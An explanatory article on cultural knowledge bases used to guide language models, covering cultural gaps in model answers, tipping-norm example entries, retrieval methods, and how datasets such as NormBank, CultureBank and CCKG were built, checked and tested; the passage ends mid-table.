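# Cultural knowledge bases for guiding AI models, and who settles their disputed entries

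## What is a cultural knowledge base, and why use one to guide a model?

A cultural knowledge base is an organised store of statements about what people in a group do, believe or expect. People can read and edit the statements, and software can query them. Developers build these stores because the language models behind chatbots answer questions about some cultures much better than about others. Software can look up the relevant statements when a user asks something, or a developer can train the model on them beforehand. The aim in both cases is cultural alignment, meaning answers that fit the norms and knowledge of the culture a request concerns. A norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave, such as leaving money for a waiter.

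### Why a model answers better about some cultures

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, that the model makes these predictions across a huge collection of text while training adjusts its weights (learned numerical settings) to reduce its errors. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. Many also steer it with people's rankings of its answers.

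Both stages can favour some cultures. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* that a few cultures can dominate the training text, and that the people who rate answers bring their own norms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most training data comes from Western sources. It cites an earlier study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

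The mix of training text seems to explain part of the gap. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared what OLMo-7B wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures with its training text. Cultures that appeared often in the text yielded more memorised items, and some rare ones yielded none. The model also tended to name very common items whatever the culture. The study covered only one model, though, and other results fit less neatly. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that Mixtral, a model trained mainly on English, German and Spanish, did substantially better in Russian than in Hindi, Japanese or Chinese.

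Newer models still answer questions about some cultures better than others. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 languages. Doubao-2.0-Pro-H, a Chinese model, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Chinese questions by 55.7 points to 38.3 but lost to it on the Korean ones by 34.0 to 59.7. Harder questions in one language could not cause this reversal, so it probably reflects differences in how developers trained the two models. Users also get little warning of these gaps, because most of the models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%.

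Those were questions of fact. For norms, the best recent evidence comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four leading models of the time to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, and compared the estimates with a survey of some 25,000 people. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. For many scenarios the models were also poor at picking out which societies were stricter. When the researchers named no society at all, the answers came closest to the models' own estimates for the United States in three of the four models, and second closest in the fourth. (They were not especially close to what Americans had actually told the survey.)

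The survey samples were mostly students and not nationally representative, so the exact figures call for some caution. Errors were smaller for richer societies, but most of that difference shrank or vanished once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were. More importantly for the case for knowledge bases, Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts failed to draw it out. A knowledge base can supply missing information, but if the models already have it, better prompting might achieve the same result with less work.

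### A small knowledge base about tipping

The basic statement in many of these stores is a triple, made of a subject, a relation and an object: "tipping", "has status", "customary". Triples that share subjects and objects link up into a network, which is a knowledge graph. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, define theirs as

$$G = (V, E), \qquad E \subseteq V \times R \times V.$$

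Here $V$ is the set of things the graph connects (in their case, actions), $R$ is the set of relations, and $E$ is the set of triples, each of which joins two members of $V$ by a member of $R$. One of their examples joins "gives a gift" to "gets thanked" by a relation that stands for an effect on the giver. Other builders define the triple differently. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) uses a concept, a cultural group and a short statement, and gives the example (tipping; Japan; Not a common practice).

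A triple about tipping can be true in one country and false in another, so it needs extra fields. Each of the five entries below has fields for place, setting and source.

The American entries are based on Pew Research Center's *Services Americans do and don’t tip for*. Among US adults who eat at sit-down restaurants, 92% said they always or often tip there. The share was 12% at fast casual restaurants, which have no servers. Pew surveyed 11,945 adults in August 2023, according to its *Tipping Culture in America*. Two of the Japanese entries are based on the Japan National Tourism Organization's page for travellers, *Tipping*. The last comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who prompted GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to write cultural statements and then merged the similar ones.

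| Entry | Triple | Place | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-1 | tipping – has status – customary | United States | sit-down restaurants | Pew Research Center, survey of August 2023 |
| US-2 | tipping – has status – not customary | United States | fast casual restaurants | Pew Research Center, survey of August 2023 |
| JP-1 | tipping – has status – not customary | Japan | restaurants, cafes and bars | JNTO, undated |
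| JP-2 | tipping – has status – sometimes acceptable | Japan | private guides used to overseas practice | JNTO, undated |
| JP-3 | tipping – has status – possibly rude | Japan | (blank) | Nguyen and colleagues, text from GPT-3.5 |

The table is based on an ontology, the scheme of classes and relations that determines what kinds of statement a knowledge base can hold. A class is a kind of thing, such as "restaurant". This ontology has only one relation, "has status", so it cannot record how much to tip. It also needs category boundaries, the rules for what counts as a member of each class. If "restaurant" covers every place that sells meals, US-1 is false at a burrito counter.

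Someone also has to decide what share makes a practice "customary", because Pew's survey sets no threshold. Its shares run from 92% at sit-down restaurants through 61% for taxis and ride services and 25% at coffee shops to 12% at fast casual places. The entry also goes slightly beyond its source, since the survey asked people what they do and a norm concerns what others expect of them.

JP-3 shows how a setting gets lost. Some of the statements GPT-3.5 produced were about restaurants and others were about service staff in general, but the merging step put them all under "tipping".

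### The same knowledge in weights and in a store

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether to leave a tip at a ramen shop in Osaka. Without a knowledge base, the model answers from its weights. It will very likely get this right, because the custom is famous; GPT-3.5 produced the material for JP-3 without looking anything up. A knowledge base has more to offer on norms that few people have written about. But even for a famous custom, nobody can open the model and find an entry on Japanese restaurants. What the model learned about them in training is spread across a great many numbers that also serve every other task, with no source attached.

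A store lets developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant texts or entries and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. In the system that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built, software first turns the user's question into a search query. It compares the query with the stored entries, each converted into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It adds the closest matches to the prompt, in some versions only after the model has checked that they are relevant, and the model writes its answer. If the search works, the prompt for the Osaka question would contain JP-1. Basing an answer on supplied sources, instead of on training alone, is called grounding.

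The two arrangements differ most when something changes. Ryall (2025), in *Tipping in Japan remains taboo as tourism takes off*, reports that some Japanese bars and restaurants have put out tip jars for foreign visitors, much to the annoyance of locals. The jars are still rare, but if they became normal, an editor could quickly rewrite JP-1 and the next traveller's answer could reflect the change. Türkoğlu describes a small test in which Lewis and colleagues gave a RAG system a copy of Wikipedia from 2016. It correctly named 70% of the world leaders of 2016 but only 4% of those of 2018. Swapping the copy changed the answers without retraining the model that wrote them.

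A model's weights have no such row to rewrite. Some methods change a single fact by adjusting the weights directly, but related facts often don't change to match. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), reports a benchmark on which these methods carried over fewer than half of the knock-on changes, while putting the new fact in the prompt did better. In the tipping case, a model might learn that Osaka restaurants now expect a tip and still tell a visitor to budget only for the menu price. Making many edits in a row causes further problems. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested 8,000 successive edits, and older methods such as ROME and MEMIT scored below 50% both at reproducing the new facts and at generalising from them.

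Fine-tuning a model on the entries falls in between. The table stays outside the model, where people can edit it, but a change to JP-1 affects the model only after another round of training. The model may not learn the contents of the source column unless the training examples teach it to cite them.

### What the case for a store assumes

Nguyen and colleagues give four drawbacks of relying on what a model has learned in training: the model depends on the quality of its training text, nobody can see which piece of knowledge it used, developers therefore cannot control it well, and users cannot interpret it. Under the right conditions, an explicit store could address each drawback, because people could inspect it, correct it, trace its entries to a source and use it with more than one model.

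Inspection only helps if the norm can be put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses restaurant tipping as an example of an implicit norm, which people follow without being able to state it precisely. Diners in a tipping culture can recognise a stingy tip, but the right amount varies with the kind of restaurant, the service and the location, and few could write down the rule. US-1 records that a custom exists but leaves out most of what people need to know to follow it. Size also makes inspection harder. Nguyen and colleagues' collection has 167,000 statements, so an error that anyone could see may still go unnoticed.

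A correction changes an answer only if the software finds the corrected entry and the model uses it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) says that RAG moves the reliability problem from the model to the retriever. A model that receives the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that retrieved cultural entries often matched the country in the question but not the situation, or the situation but not the country. This happens when a visitor asks about a burrito counter in Texas and gets an answer based on US-1, even though every row in the table is sound.

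Tracing an entry to its source assumes that the source has some authority. JP-1 cites a national tourism body, and an editor who wanted to add taxis could cite Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025), whose visitor guide has the advantage of a date. JP-3 comes from a language model. Nguyen and colleagues attach a frequency of nine to the merged statement behind it, but that number counts how often GPT-3.5 generated something similar, not how many people in Japan vouched for it. Moving knowledge into a table also doesn't correct the imbalance in the original text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that about 19% of the entries in one store they used, and 25% in another, concerned the United States.

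Some indirect evidence suggests that many models can share one knowledge base. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write down the norms relevant to a situation and gave its output to fourteen other models, which they left unchanged. All fourteen then gave responses that better reflected the reference norms, and the smallest models improved most. This evidence is indirect because the trained model wrote new norms for each situation instead of retrieving them from a shared store. Zhang and colleagues also stress that having cultural knowledge available does not settle which norms apply. The benefits of lookup may vary more between models. When Chen and colleagues gave several models the same web search tool, two gained 4 to 5 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nothing.

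These assumptions raise two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether a store improves a model's answers, and by how much compared with a plain prompt or an ordinary web search. Experiments can address this, at least where people agree on what a good answer is.

The other question is who decides what the store contains when people disagree, which can't be answered with a benchmark score. Suppose an editor extends the ontology to include the right size of a tip in an American restaurant. Pew Research Center consulted more than three dozen tipping guides and found that they widely treat 15% as the minimum and often recommend 18% to 20% or more. But in Pew's own survey, 57% of adults said they would leave 15% or less for an average meal. An editor could defend either figure as the American norm, and a model that looks up the entry will repeat whichever one the editor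 chose. Whether a model should urge a custom on the user rather than just describe it is a separate question. Editors could disagree about JP-3 in the same way, since the tourism organisation's page advises discretion and an envelope but never calls a tip rude.

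## How are cultural knowledge bases built, and whose word do they record?

JP-3, the entry that calls a tip in Japan possibly rude, came from a language model. Builders have also collected entries from paid annotators, web pages, Wikipedia and social media. The choice of source affects later disputes because it determines whose account goes in first and who can notice a mistake. Most of the well-known collections date from 2022 to 2024, and their builders used models that are now obsolete, so their quality scores are mainly of historical interest. But builders in 2026 still use some of the same kinds of sources, and the same people tend to be left out.

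### Annotators, web pages and Wikipedia

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) paid people to write down norms for *NormBank*. They chose 129 settings, such as a restaurant or a bus, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, list the roles people play there and the things they might do. Annotators then described the conditions under which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a cafe is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work. NormBank has 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each, so it is much less likely than JP-3 to leave out the setting a norm depends on.

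The annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some wrote about other countries. One marked honouring your ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who apparently didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The project had no way to ask people in Cambodia.

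To improve quality, Ziems and colleagues tested the workers, wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions and ran three random audits. Even so, outside evaluators judged only 55% of the sampled situations correct. Some of the shortfall is probably honest disagreement, which the researchers attribute to differences in age, profession and worldview. They released the norms with the annotators' answers to surveys about politics and moral values, so users can at least study how the annotators' views shaped the entries.

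Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, built the CANDLE collection from 365 million English web pages. For food customs by country, their software found 300 million sentences that named a country. It dropped sentences on other subjects and reports of single events, such as someone's trip to Germany to eat currywurst, which left 769,000. It then grouped similar sentences and discarded weak groups, leaving 8,800. GPT-3 wrote a one-sentence summary of each group. Across all topics, CANDLE has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 groups.

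CANDLE can include claims from anyone whose English page was in the crawl, including people describing cultures they know only as visitors. It leaves out people who write only in other languages. The checking was fairly light. One engineer spent a day writing about 200 patterns for rejecting bad sentences, and Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly live in the United States and India, rated a sample. The researchers encouraged workers who didn't know a custom to search the web, so some of them were checking web text against other web text. But an editor can at least trace a CANDLE sentence to the page it came from.

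Wikipedia brings in more local writers. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the CultureAtlas dataset. They started with each country's Wikipedia pages on topics such as dining etiquette and marriage and followed links up to two steps out. They added the versions of these pages in the country's main language, translated into English. A language model then picked out sentences that stated a general norm, and the researchers kept 127,000 from 41,000 pages.

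The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because they expected its editors to argue until they had removed the controversies and found common ground. One of their own examples casts doubt on this. A statement that Catalonia has "a strong social and political consensus" on policies supporting the Catalan language is labelled true, though many people in Spain would dispute it. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, judged the statement false, and the researchers counted its answer as an error.

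Five human judges, who identified with regions and groups in countries such as the United States, China, Korea and India, checked CultureAtlas. They looked at ten random samples from each processing step and passed 93% of the finished true statements. But the dataset covers 193 countries and more than 2,500 ethnic and language groups, so nearly all of them had no member among the judges. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that competent annotators are extremely hard to find at this scale.

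Researchers still use Wikipedia in this way. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) used a language model to extract knowledge graphs from 5,848 articles on Latin American cultures, and took its test questions from the same articles. If an article is wrong, the graph and the answer key will probably both contain the error, and the test will score it as correct.

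### CultureBank: from comments to entries

Shi, Li and colleagues built *CultureBank* from social media in 2024. They argued that formal sources miss everyday practice, and that earlier collections presented customs that vary within a group as if everyone in it followed them. CultureBank has about 12,000 entries, called cultural descriptors, from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit.

The TikTok data started as 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023 on posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". Three student researchers labelled 280 comments as relevant to culture or not, and a small model trained on these labels sorted the rest with about 79% accuracy, which left 400,000 comments. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, then turned each comment into a structured record. One example starts with a traveller who left a tip in Japan, which the owner returned.

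| Field | Value in the tipping example |
|---|---|
| Cultural group | Japan |
| Context | in Japan |
| Actor | customers |
| Recipient | service staff |
| Actor's behaviour | attempt to tip |
| Goal | express gratitude |
| Topic | social norms and etiquette |
| Agreement | 0 |

A record can also hold the relation between the two parties, the recipient's behaviour and any other description. Agreement is 1 if the comment supports the practice in the record and 0 if it doesn't. In this example, the record is about tipping in Japan and the comment suggests that people there don't accept tips, so agreement is 0. In a check of 240 records, the model filled in 82% of the fields correctly.

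Next, software merges similar names for cultural groups. Within each group, it joins each record's fields into one text and clusters records with similar meanings, using the same kind of numerical comparison as retrieval. This method can put "Japanese people tip" and "Japanese people don't tip" in different clusters, so they would never count against each other. To prevent this, the pipeline has an optional step that rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips the agreement score. The researchers discarded any cluster with fewer than five comments, because one or two people may just be describing an odd experience. Another model then summarised each remaining cluster as a single entry.

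For a cluster of $n$ comments with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the agreement level is their average:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad a_i \in \{0, 1\}, \quad n \geq 5.$$

CultureBank stores each entry's agreement level to one decimal place. An entry on Australia records that tipping is not common or expected, with an agreement level of 0.5. A user can tell that the commenters were split but not why. They may have had different kinds of restaurant in mind, or some may have been locals and others tourists.

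A low agreement level can also reverse what an entry means. One entry says that South Africans express frustration at having to calculate prices and taxes when they pay. Its agreement level is 0.1, which means that roughly nine in ten of the comments behind it did not support the statement. If a developer puts only the entry's text in a prompt, the model will get close to the opposite of what most commenters reported.

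More fundamentally, the score measures agreement among commenters, who may not belong to the culture. The record about the returned tip is filed under "Japan", although a traveller wrote the comment. On Reddit, the forums that supplied the most relevant comments included AskAnAmerican, AskEurope and ones for France and the Netherlands. Both parts leave out people who don't post in English. Shi and colleagues point out that many ordinary customs are missing too, since people mostly post under "#cultureshock" when something surprises them.

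Student researchers checked a sample of 200 TikTok entries and rated 93.3% "traceable", meaning that an internet search turned up enough related material. They avoided calling the entries factual because they themselves often didn't belong to the group described. They also reviewed comments that their filters flagged as controversial and removed, among other things, very subjective or negative opinions. This keeps out a lot of abuse, but probably also some genuine complaints about local norms.

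The researchers then fine-tuned models on the TikTok entries, first on 9,402 entries and then on questions and answers about 2,000 entries that the model had handled badly. They tested the models with practical questions based on entries held back from training, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the relevant entry. The score of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, rose from 66.9 to 68.7, and the smaller Llama-2-7B's rose from 62.5 to 64.7. A Mixtral trained on 60,000 CANDLE statements scored 65.2, lower than Mixtral without fine-tuning, although Shi and colleagues caution that the two training sets differ too much for a fair comparison.

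Two researchers also compared answers from the fine-tuned Mixtral and the original in 50 cases. They preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 44% of them and called 38% a tie. They often found it hard to choose, partly because they did not come from the cultures concerned.

Results on outside tests were mixed. One version of Mixtral, trained to imitate good answers, improved by about two points at matching national survey responses and by up to 1.6 points at drawing inferences that American and Indian annotators accept. Another version, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, scored highest on CultureBank's own test, but its score on the inference task fell from 59.9 to 56.3 for the United States and from 60.8 to 55.4 for India. The outside results probably deserve more weight, because GPT-4 graded CultureBank's own test and also generated the examples used to train the model that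 produced the test's questions.

### Asking a model instead of people

JP-3 comes from Mango, a 2024 collection by Nguyen and colleagues. They seeded it with 286 cultural groups from CANDLE and a list of everyday concepts, and GPT-3.5 added more than 10,000 groups as it generated statements. The team estimated that the process could run in under five hours, and the model calls cost $112. Coverage is very uneven, with 5,788 entries for "Western countries" and 73 for Maori culture. Mechanical Turk workers rated a sample slightly above CANDLE for cultural relevance (1.53 against 1.42 out of 2), but about a fifth of them said they were unfamiliar with the cultures they were judging.

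Mango's makers concede that they cannot trace its statements to a source, so nobody can tell whose word it records. They also concede that they don't know what GPT-3.5's undocumented training text left out.

Tonga and colleagues took this approach further in their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CCKG) of January 2026. Tonga explains the idea in *AI models are becoming cultural archives*, an article from Tonga's university, MBZUAI. Models learn from text written within particular cultures, so they may also have picked up shared assumptions about what leads to what. The team wanted chains of actions because many customs, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding, make little sense as isolated facts.

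CCKG joins actions by five relations. In their names, "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for others.

| Relation | What it links to an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xNext | what the person will likely want to do next | buys groceries → wants to cook |
| xEffect | the effect on the person | gives a gift → gets thanked |
| xNeed | what the person must do first | cooks a meal → gathers ingredients |
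| oNext | what others will likely want to do next | calls the police → others want to dispatch officers |
| oEffect | the effect on others | insults someone → others feel angry |

Because the relations aren't specific to any culture, the cultural content has to come from the prompts, which name a country and one of 65 subtopics, such as breakfast or mourning clothes. Tonga and colleagues covered China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, treating each country as one culture. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to build one graph in English for each country and a second in the local language for every country except England.

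In the first stage, GPT-4o writes as many "if this action, then that one" statements as it can for each subtopic. The second stage runs for three rounds and expands only the xNext and oNext statements. The model fills in steps between the two actions and also continues from the second. For "buys groceries → wants to cook", it might add "carries the groceries home" in between and "invites the neighbours to eat" at the end. To limit the growth, the algorithm keeps at most six statements per list for the next round.

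Without a further step, the graph would fill up with different wordings of the same action, and the chains would rarely meet. So the algorithm compares each new action $A_k$ with the set $U$ of actions already in the graph and finds the most similar one:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u \in U} \operatorname{sim}(A_k, u).$$

If the similarity is above 0.8, $u^*$ replaces $A_k$; otherwise, $A_k$ is added as a new action. A lower threshold would join more chains but also merge customs that differ in an important detail, such as whether a wedding gift goes to the bride or to her parents. After removing duplicates and malformed statements, the team had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other four languages.

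### What native speakers made of the graph

This collection was checked better than the earlier ones in one respect, because the raters came from the countries concerned. Tonga and colleagues hired two people per country, each a native speaker who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were both natives. They judged whether each sampled statement was correct and whether it was culturally relevant, meaning specific to the country rather than true almost everywhere. They also judged whether whole chains were coherent. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

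| Country and language | Culturally relevant | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
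| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

The most striking result is the Arabic one for Egypt, where raters found 82.8% of the statements correct but only 13.4% specific to Egypt, so GPT-4o mostly wrote true statements that could apply almost anywhere. In the English graph, 56.9% of the statements were specific to Egypt. Chinese and Japanese show the same pattern less strongly, and Indonesian slightly reverses it.

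Tonga and colleagues conclude that current models express cultural knowledge most accurately in English, probably because they had less training text in other languages. Another possible reason is that English writing about Egypt is often for outsiders and dwells on what makes the country different, while Egyptians writing in Arabic can take that for granted. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, or whether a model is weak in Arabic or in knowledge of Egypt. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes a design that could help. Models answer the same cultural questions in a local language and in English, for 13 languages, along with questions that don't depend on culture, which measure general ability in the language.

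The raters were a narrow group. All ten had university degrees, although the team required only a high-school education, and two people can hardly represent the range of practice in Indonesia or China. They judged 2,943 statements, about 5% of the graph. In a separate check of statements about weddings and death, native speakers found stereotypes or unfair generalisations in 20% of the Japanese-language sample and at most 8.3% of any other sample. Tonga and colleagues advise against treating CCKG as a formal dataset or using it in products without careful thought.

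### Does the graph help other models?

The team tested CCKG on twelve small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights each. The models answered multiple-choice questions from IndoCulture, which covers eleven Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture, which covers thirteen Arab countries. Software looked up either five relevant statements or one chain to add to the prompt.

On IndoCulture, accuracy rose by about one point on average. With English prompts, the gain ranged from 0.7 points for English chains to 1.2 for Indonesian ones, compared with 0.6 for Mango's statements. Even this small gain may overstate how much the graph helps, because the team adapted the graph's topics from IndoCulture's. On ArabCulture, Arabic statements with English prompts raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, but every other combination of content and prompt language lowered it by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

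Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. With the Arabic statements and English prompts, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while Gemma2-9B-IT fell from 57.3% to 42.9%. Half of the models had started at 35% or less, which is close to guessing among three options, so they may have been too weak to use any help. The graph also covers only Egypt, one of the thirteen Arab countries, so a question about another country could easily bring up an Egyptian custom, which may be worse than retrieving nothing.

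The gains were larger when the models wrote stories. Three of them wrote five-sentence stories on 25 of the graph's subtopics, set in China, Egypt or Indonesia, and two native speakers scored each story from 1 to 10. For stories in English, adding a CCKG chain improved cultural relevance for all three models in all three countries, by an average of about 1.1 points, while Mango's statements added about 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B's Egyptian stories improved most, from 6.3 to 8.7. Stories in the local languages improved less consistently, and Llama's and Qwen's Arabic stories did not improve in cultural relevance.

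The larger gain for stories isn't surprising. Their subjects came from the graph's own list, so the graph always had something on them. A story also improves with any suitable local detail, whereas a multiple-choice question needs the one detail that separates the right answer from two plausible wrong ones. CCKG therefore seems useful for adding local detail to English text, but the evidence that it helps models choose correctly is much weaker.

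### Correcting models with a record taken from models

Building a cultural knowledge base from a model's statements in order to correct models is somewhat circular. How much this matters depends on which model receives the statements. A small model can gain information it lacked from GPT-4o's statements, but it will also inherit GPT-4o's mistakes and gaps. It is less clear what a model could gain from its own statements.

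An experiment with CANDLE tested this directly. GPT-3 answered 77.0% of 500 quiz questions about culture correctly unaided, 75.4% when given relevant statements it had written earlier, and 81.4% when given CANDLE's statements from the web. The small drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign that GPT-3's own statements helped. Nguyen and colleagues also found these statements vaguer than CANDLE's. On Chinese clothing, for example, GPT-3 wrote that people wear coats and scarves in winter, while CANDLE included the custom of wearing white at funerals.

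With Mango, by contrast, human raters judged that GPT-3.5 wrote better replies in conversations between people from different cultures when its prompt included statements that GPT-3.5 had generated. In a comparison on 100 such conversations, raters preferred the replies based on Mango and those based on CANDLE equally often. The improvement fits a possibility that Eriksson and colleagues left open, that models sometimes have the relevant knowledge but don't use it when given an ordinary prompt. If so, a model's own statements can help it use what it has learned, but they can't add customs it never learned. If it learned a custom wrongly, the statements will repeat the error in a form that looks like outside evidence.

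Models also helped build the other collections. GPT-3 proposed behaviours for NormBank, and Llama-2 interpreted TikTok comments. But if someone challenged an entry in those collections, an editor could go back to an annotator's judgement or the original comment. CCKG has no such earlier record to consult, and asking GPT-4o again would mostly show whether it is consistent.

In 2025, *Culture Cartography*, by Ziems, Held and colleagues, proposed a different division of labour for finding knowledge that matters to members of a culture and that models lack. Users steer the process towards what is important in their culture, while a model steers it towards what the researchers need. A store copied from a model contains only what that model could already produce, so it can't fill that model's gaps. The method still depends on finding members of each culture who are willing to take part, a difficulty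 that Fung and colleagues also had with CultureAtlas.

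## Does looking up cultural entries improve a model's answers?

Adding entries from CCKG to the prompt changed small models' test scores by about a point on average. Researchers have measured gains of more than 30 points with other knowledge bases, but also some losses. Following one question through the lookup helps explain why the results vary so much.

### How software finds an entry

Suppose a traveller writes, "Our guide took us round the bars and restaurants of Osaka all evening. Should we tip?" The right entry in the small tipping table is JP-2, which records that tips are sometimes acceptable for private guides used to overseas practice.

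The software first rewrites the message as a short query, such as "tipping after a guided evening of bars and restaurants in Osaka". An embedding model then converts the query into a vector, the list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The entries already have vectors of their own. To compare the query's vector $q$ with an entry's vector $d$, the software typically computes the cosine of the angle between them:

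$$\operatorname{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software ranks the entries by this score and keeps the top few. The scores below are invented.

| Entry | What it records | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| JP-1 | Japan, restaurants, cafes and bars: not customary | 0.86 |
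| JP-3 | Japan, no setting given: possibly rude | 0.81 |
| JP-2 | Japan, private guides used to overseas practice: sometimes acceptable | 0.79 |
| US-1 | United States, sit-down restaurants: customary | 0.68 |
| US-2 | United States, fast casual restaurants: not customary | 0.61 |

JP-1 ranks first because the question mentions bars and restaurants in Japan, even though the traveller wants to tip the guide. If the system keeps only the top entry, the model will probably advise against a tip. If it keeps two, adding JP-3 makes the advice even more discouraging. The prompt includes JP-2 only if the system keeps at least three entries.

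Some systems then ask a model whether each retrieved entry is relevant. JP-1 could easily pass a yes-or-no check, since it is about tipping in Japan. Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, use a finer check, in which a model scores each text from 0 to 5 on relevance, usefulness, clarity and compatibility with the question's language and culture. The total is

$$s_{\text{tot}} = s_{\text{rel}} + 0.5\,(s_{\text{use}} + s_{\text{clar}} + s_{\text{comp}}).$$

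A text needs a total score of at least 6 and at least 2 on every criterion. If JP-1 scored 3 for relevance, 1 for usefulness and 4 on the other two, its total would be 7.5, but the low usefulness score would still rule it out.

Finally, the software adds the remaining entries to the prompt, and the model writes its answer. Developers often include a warning about the entries. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues told the model to use its background knowledge if the texts didn't help, and Zhang and colleagues warned in their retrieval prompt that entries "may describe a different country, group, or situation".

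### A large store against web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built their store by merging four collections, for a total of about 468,000 entries.

| Source | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | 239,376 | summaries of Wikipedia articles |
| Cube | 198,896 | landmarks, art and food from eight countries |
| CultureBank | 22,990 | practices described on TikTok and Reddit |
| SeeGULL | 6,871 | stereotypes, labelled as stereotypes |

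Looking up cultural entries is less useful than it sounds. Many entries have little to do with everyday behaviour. One CultureAtlas summary describes a German satirical party, and a typical Cube entry just says that a dish is from Brazilian cuisine. Cube makes up 42% of the store, but only one of its eight countries, the United States, was among the ten in the main test. CultureAtlas and CultureBank also lean towards the United States, where models need the least help.

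The researchers tested three models that are small by current standards: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. For each question, they retrieved five entries from the knowledge base, with and without a relevance check. They compared the knowledge base with Google search only for Gemini, because the other two models had no such search service.

The study tested three models on about 34,000 multiple-choice questions from the BLEnD test about everyday life in ten countries. Across the models, the best way of using the store of cultural entries gave the right answer 80.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than no lookup (p = .09). Search helped Gemini most, especially on Ethiopia, where its accuracy was 60.3% unaided, 62.9% with the best version of the store and 74.2% with search. GPT-4o mini did best with the store, while OLMo did equally well unaided and with the best version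 of the store.

The store did somewhat better on NormAd, a set of about 2,600 short stories that ask whether a character behaved acceptably. In one story, a guest in Egypt greets everyone individually before sitting down. Across the models, entries that had passed the relevance check improved answers significantly compared with no lookup. But search was again best for Gemini. GPT-4o mini did best with no lookup when the question also stated the value at stake, such as respect and modesty, perhaps because the stated value already gave it most of the information it needed.

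On a third test, search made Gemini much worse. The researchers described a person by a trait, such as "a fighter", and offered four nationalities. They counted only a question mark, for "unsure", as correct. Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it, probably because web pages repeat stereotypes as fact. The store had no such effect overall. Across the models, its best version made stereotyped answers slightly less common, although it contained thousands of stereotypes. Its entries begin "One stereotype of…", which may have helped the models recognise that the question was testing for stereotypes, but the researchers didn't test this.

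### Survey respondents as entries

*ValuesRAG*, by Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), describes a store in which each entry summarises one respondent to the World Values Survey. The survey questioned 97,221 people worldwide between 2017 and 2022. A model summarised each respondent's answers to 207 questions about values, and separately described their country, age, education, religion and so on.

The task was to predict how people in six other surveys answered questions about their values. For each person, software found the 100 World Values Survey respondents with the most similar backgrounds. A second model reranked them, and the value summaries of the top three went into the prompt. The researchers reduced all answers to "agree" or "disagree". The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini predicted correctly.

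| Survey region | Question only | With the person's background | With retrieved summaries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 61.6 | 70.0 |
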